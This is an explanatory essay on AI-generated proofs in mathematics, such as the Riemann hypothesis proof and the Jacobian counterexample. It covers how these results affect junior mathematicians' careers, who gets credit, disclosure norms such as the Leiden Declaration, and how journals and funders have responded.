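Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about a sum over powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so a reader can follow much of the argument but has to rely on Lean for the hardest parts.

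Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full, which may help readers more than the general argument does. An earlier AI result, in OpenAI's October release, ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) suggested a similar approach to that result, inviting people to explore the argument, with AI's help, on the related "tenth discriminant" problem.

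That problem comes from number systems in which prime factorization may not be unique. If one adds √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Nine systems of this general type, built from the square root of a negative number, do have unique factorization, and mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that there is no tenth. Since people already know the answer, they can concentrate on how the new method reaches it. Tao presented the challenge as a way for AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

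It is unclear how long this will take. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments fairly soon and plans to write a proper account and give talks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years. The compact edition supports Alpöge's hope that the proof can be shortened, but Rubinstein's thirteen unproved hypotheses suggest that explaining it will take longer than shortening it. Tao pointed out that one advantage of a human author is that people can ask them questions.

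Kanjilal quotes a much harsher remark by Tao, who said that AI companies were "strip-mining the landscape" and that people had learned almost no mathematics from the work. Kanjilal doesn't say where Tao made the remark, and Tao's post on the day of the announcement was more patient.

### The precedent of the four colour theorem

Mathematicians have accepted opaque proofs before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, far too many for most people to verify by hand. Some mathematicians objected, but the field came to accept the theorem, and other researchers later formalised the proof. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also relied on large computer calculations, and he lists both results among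 the theorems that now have formal proofs.

This is good evidence that mathematics can function with proofs that nobody has read in full. It is less reassuring about proofs that nobody understands, because Appel and Haken knew exactly why theirs worked. The computer checked the cases of an argument that people had devised. Every map contains at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, and for each arrangement, a four-colouring of a smaller map can be extended to the whole map. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist.

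People are still looking for parts of the idea behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Waiting may not give them a simple version, since for decades after the four colour theorem was proved in 1976, nobody found a proof that avoided the computer. There is more reason for hope this time, because Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its length in five days, and mathematicians can now use AI to help explain proofs as well as find them.

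## Effects on mathematicians' careers, credit and publication

Akhil Mathew, who had asked Alpöge about the conjecture, described the moment to Roytburg as "a very rapid and very unsettling change… especially for junior mathematicians", a remark that *Fortune* shortened for its headline. Junior mathematicians, unlike most senior ones, still have to earn permanent posts, largely by solving open problems, and a model may now solve those problems first.

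### What junior mathematicians stand to lose

A doctoral student usually spends several years on at most a few open problems. The supervisor looks for an unsolved problem that a beginner could solve, and the resulting papers are most of what a hiring committee has to judge. A postdoc on a two- or three-year contract depends on papers in the same way, so both need their problems to stay open until they solve them.

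Models can often solve the problems that suit beginners. Understanding AI points out that this could make students harder to train, because they learn to do research on these problems. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody using a model solves a student's problem first. Over four years, the chance is 34%. A student who loses a problem in the fourth year may not have time to start another, as a professor could.

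A disproof can also remove a research topic. Anyone writing a thesis towards a proof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more variables lost their topic on 19 July. The counterexample raised new questions, such as why only one kind of slice works in Tao's explanation. But van Dobben de Bruyn had answered that one by August, so a student who took it up in July would probably have been too late.

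For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, collected anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 universities. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports 268 replies. Nearly 70% of respondents were becoming less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said that the pace of AI was draining their motivation. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

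The survey began as a questionnaire for a letter to the MIT department about the trouble AI was causing, and then spread. Worried people were probably more likely to answer, so the true share among all young mathematicians may have been well below 70%. But the replies came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the share may have risen since.

The answers about spending suggest a second pressure, which affects even students whose own problems no model has worked on. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents who use AI in their research don't like using it, yet more than 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or some 45 people, spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, which comes to $2,400 a year from a student's or postdoc's income. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind others in publishing.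 If committees count papers and AI helps some candidates write more of them, candidates who work without it are at a disadvantage.

Established mathematicians have lost problems too. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work in probability, told the French Mathematical Society, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone." AFP reported the remark in October, in Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*. He may have made it in the talk of 8 October listed in AgoraVox's *Intelligence artificielle et Mathématiques* (2026), two days after OpenAI published its 722 papers. AFP doesn't name the problems, so it is unclear whether AI had solved them or had only made them seem pointless to pursue. Either way, Duminil-Copin keeps his post and his reputation, whereas a student who lost every avenue of research would have no thesis.

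### Who expects to gain

Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that it was "a great time to be alive, personally". He is already a professor, and his main project, Lean, becomes more important with every long AI proof that needs checking, so his enthusiasm isn't evidence about the prospects of somebody looking for a first job.

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who received a Fields Medal in July, made a more general case for optimism. He told a press conference that mathematicians would supply the theories and frameworks while AI did some of the technical details, and that people would redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improved, according to Understanding AI. Computers have already made routine some calculations that once counted as research. But students have usually learned to form their own ideas by spending years on technical details, and Deng doesn't explain how they would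 learn if a machine did that work. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same medal, said at the press conference that he didn't think the profession would survive in its present form.

In the AFP report, Stéphane Mallat, a leading French applied mathematician, rejected a comparison with the farm workers whom tractors displaced. He argued that those workers had to move and retrain, whereas people who know mathematics can do many other things. His argument is reassuring about mathematicians' incomes but much less so about research posts, since it assumes that some mathematicians will leave research. François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, told AFP that he was "not at all pessimistic" about the science. He was concerned about doctoral study and how people enter the profession. Mathew had expressed similar concerns in July.

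Other people expect AI to open research to those outside universities. After the Jacobian news, Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, hailed the return of the "gentleman scientist", the wealthy amateur who pays for his own research. Roytburg objected that Alpöge is not a hobbyist. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is better evidence for Tan's view, because it came from a model that anyone could pay to use. But companies keep their strongest models to themselves for weeks or months, and their employees have used those models on the most famous problems. So amateurs may be able to do more research than before but still have little chance of solving such problems first. Wider access also doesn't help people who need to be paid to do mathematics.

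### Cuts in the United States

Young American mathematicians were already short of funding and doctoral places. Roytburg writes that federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72% under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation. Roytburg also reports that doctoral admissions at top research universities are down 15% this autumn, the second decline in a row, and that George Washington University will admit no funded students to its mathematics doctorate.

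The article gives no source for these figures. It doesn't specify which periods the 72% compares, or whether the figure covers all spending or only new grants, which can fall much faster than total spending because earlier grants continue to pay out. The 15% may describe doctoral admissions in every subject, not only mathematics. The figures are therefore not reliable measures of how far mathematics has shrunk.

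It isn't clear that AI caused these cuts, whatever their exact size, and the Jacobian disproof can't have caused them. American universities make most of their doctoral offers by April, so this autumn's intake was largely settled before OpenAI's unit distance result in May and the Jacobian disproof in July. Roytburg also says the funding cuts came "even before AI threatened their work".

AI could still affect later budgets. Understanding AI notes that the public may be less willing to pay for mathematicians if it believes machines can replace them. Michael Harris of Columbia University and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University pointed the publication's reporter to a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. The report shows that officials are using AI to argue for spending money elsewhere, but it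 does not show that any department has lost funding as a result.

### Who got the credit for the counterexample

Later papers credit the map to Alpöge. In the introduction to a paper on further counterexamples, Gao attributes the disproof to Alpöge without mentioning Fable, then credits and dates the follow-up work by Gallagher, Tao and Speyer. No journal had reviewed any of this work when it appeared, but the dates were public and nobody seems to have disputed them.

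Gallagher posted the family on Zenodo, a public repository that gives each item a permanent identifier and records later versions. A post on X has neither, and its author can delete it. Both appeared within two days and without peer review, but the Zenodo record is much easier to cite and will probably be easier to find in twenty years.

People can agree on whom to name without agreeing on how much credit that person deserves, and outsiders don't know how much Alpöge guided Fable. This matters little for him, since he already had a reputation and a job. But if a doctoral student had posted the same map with the same two-line acknowledgement, a hiring committee would have had almost no idea what the famous result showed about the candidate.

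### The announcement and the Leiden Declaration

Less than seven weeks before the announcement, mathematicians had published voluntary recommendations on how to report such results, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of sixteen people wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that commercial interest in AI proofs often makes people "retreat behind closed doors".

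The Declaration recommends that every paper include a section on the tools and computing resources behind it. Alpöge named the model, which some authors don't do, but he left out the prompts, the number of attempts and the computing time. His post, as Smithsonian Magazine reproduces it, also doesn't mention that he worked for the model's maker. Tao disclosed more about using a chatbot for a blog post than Alpöge did about the disproof. Gao disclosed still more, in a first-page footnote that separates the author's ideas from the help of Fable and Codex, though a reader still can't tell which proofs Fable assisted with.

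The Declaration also calls on authors to look for the earlier work that made a result possible, and to say so when they can't trace it. Alpöge thanked Mathew for the question but cited no mathematics. Fable learned from published papers, and an idea in one of them may have led it to the map, but if so, nobody knows whom to credit. The post comes closer to meeting the Declaration's requirement that credit and responsibility belong only to people, because a named mathematician vouched for the formula, although he jokingly thanked the model in the same terms as a human friend.

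The announcement most clearly failed to meet the demand for peer review. The Declaration accepts blog posts and press releases only as a supplement to journals, and Alpöge seems to have published no paper on the map since. Referees were hardly needed to confirm that the map is correct, because people had checked it by the next day. But referees also ask authors to explain a result and relate it to earlier work, which Tao, Speyer and others did for Alpöge without being asked.

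The warning against early announcements is harder to apply. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objects to publicity that comes before other mathematicians can evaluate a result, often because the announcement leaves out information they need. Alpöge's post included everything necessary to evaluate the map but almost nothing that would help anyone evaluate Fable, whose performance made the post valuable to Anthropic. Millions of people saw the post and had no way to tell how much of the work the model had done.

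Bachman's *The Leiden Declaration* criticises the recommendations for protecting the culture of mathematics more than its values. The Jacobian case partly supports this objection. One of the values the Declaration lists is that anybody should be able to verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment, and Alpöge's informal post met that standard better than many journal articles do. The objection is much weaker for OpenAI's October release, because nobody could check hundreds of papers in a day and many of them had no formal proof.

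By September, mathematicians were asking AI companies for more specific information. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey about an earlier OpenAI announcement, recommends that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that they explain how AI came to be used on the problem and, when they release many results together, report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. Alpöge's post in July had given little of this information beyond the model's name.

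Pagel describes how he bypassed the journals again in November by announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website, though people could once again check the result immediately.

### Disputes over ideas shared with a model

Accusations of stolen work followed within weeks of the Jacobian disproof, though nobody claimed that the Jacobian map itself was stolen. Business Standard's *The AI maths crisis* (2026), an opinion column, reports that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology suspected OpenAI of taking his work. Thom and a collaborator, Gabor Kun, had discussed with ChatGPT an unusual approach to an open problem. According to Thom, OpenAI's solution in August used the same approach.

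Tristan Buckmaster made a similar accusation in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex while working on fluid equations. OpenAI thought their work was unlikely to have helped its models, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data on their use of its products had contributed. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had told him it would prefer him to publish without crediting Alpöge, who worked for a competitor.

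Mathematicians have argued for centuries about whether two groups had the same idea independently. Usually they can compare letters, drafts and the dates of talks. Here the relevant evidence is in a company's training records, which outsiders can't inspect. A student with one good idea is in a particularly weak position, because discussing it with a model might give it away, and working without one might mean being beaten by someone who uses a model.

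Within days of Buckmaster's accusation, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter about a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Duminil-Copin's 8 October talk had almost the same phrase in its title, followed by "28 days later".

### What journals and funders have changed

In September, many authors still did not disclose whether they had used AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked one week's new papers in two fields on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication. Of 152 papers, 85 (56%) had no statement about AI, 53 (35%) reported using it for the mathematics, 8 reported only other uses, such as editing the language, and 6 reported no use. The true share of papers with AI-assisted mathematics could be anywhere from 35% to 91%, depending on how many of the 85 papers without a statement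 also involved it.

De Bie wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used. Springer has since told the editors of a journal whose board includes De Bie that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for all journals and conferences to require detailed statements. However, editors have no reliable way to check them, and a young author may worry that a hiring committee will discount a paper written with AI. If people are honest, a rule that applies to everyone at least removes the advantage of staying silent about AI use.

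Other changes deal with the number of papers. In October arXiv introduced a provisional limit on how often any author can submit, according to LaLIST's *Modération équitable, accès équitable et IA* (2026). Six probability and statistics journals coordinated their response to a surge in submissions that they attributed largely to AI. One of them, *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, accepted no new submissions from 19 October to 8 November while its editors reviewed their policies, as Sargsyan announced in *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics takes action*. A three-week delay is more awkward for someone applying for jobs that autumn who wants to list a paper as submitted than for a professor.

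In October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme of workshops to assess AI results and set standards for using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for it. The arrangement resembles the one proposed in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, in which companies contribute money and an existing non-profit body decides how to spend it. AFP presented the programme as a first sign of resistance, which is an odd description given that AI companies are helping to fund it.

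Hiring has changed less than publishing, at least in public. The Société Mathématique de France's *Sur l'avenir de la recherche mathématique* (2026) called for support for young and insecurely employed colleagues and for new practices in recruitment and evaluation, without saying what those practices should be. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that departments rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October expected being first to solve a problem to bring less prestige, and explaining results to bring more.

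Terence Tao has proposed changes to training and hiring. He suggested declaring some kinds of problem off limits to AI so that future mathematicians have something to learn on (Lausson, 2026, *Pour le salut de la discipline*). A supervisor could follow such a rule, but a single outsider with an AI subscription could break it. Tao's later proposal is easier to enforce. In a November talk at Harvard, he argued for judging mathematicians at the blackboard instead of by the number of problems they have solved (Lausson, 2026, *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*).

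A candidate who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to answer questions about it at a blackboard, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But an hour of questions takes a committee far longer than glancing at a publication list, and it favours people who speak confidently in the committee's language. Departments with hundreds of applicants would still need a way to choose whom to question. This winter they can rely on papers that candidates wrote before July 2026, but each new group of graduates will have fewer of these.
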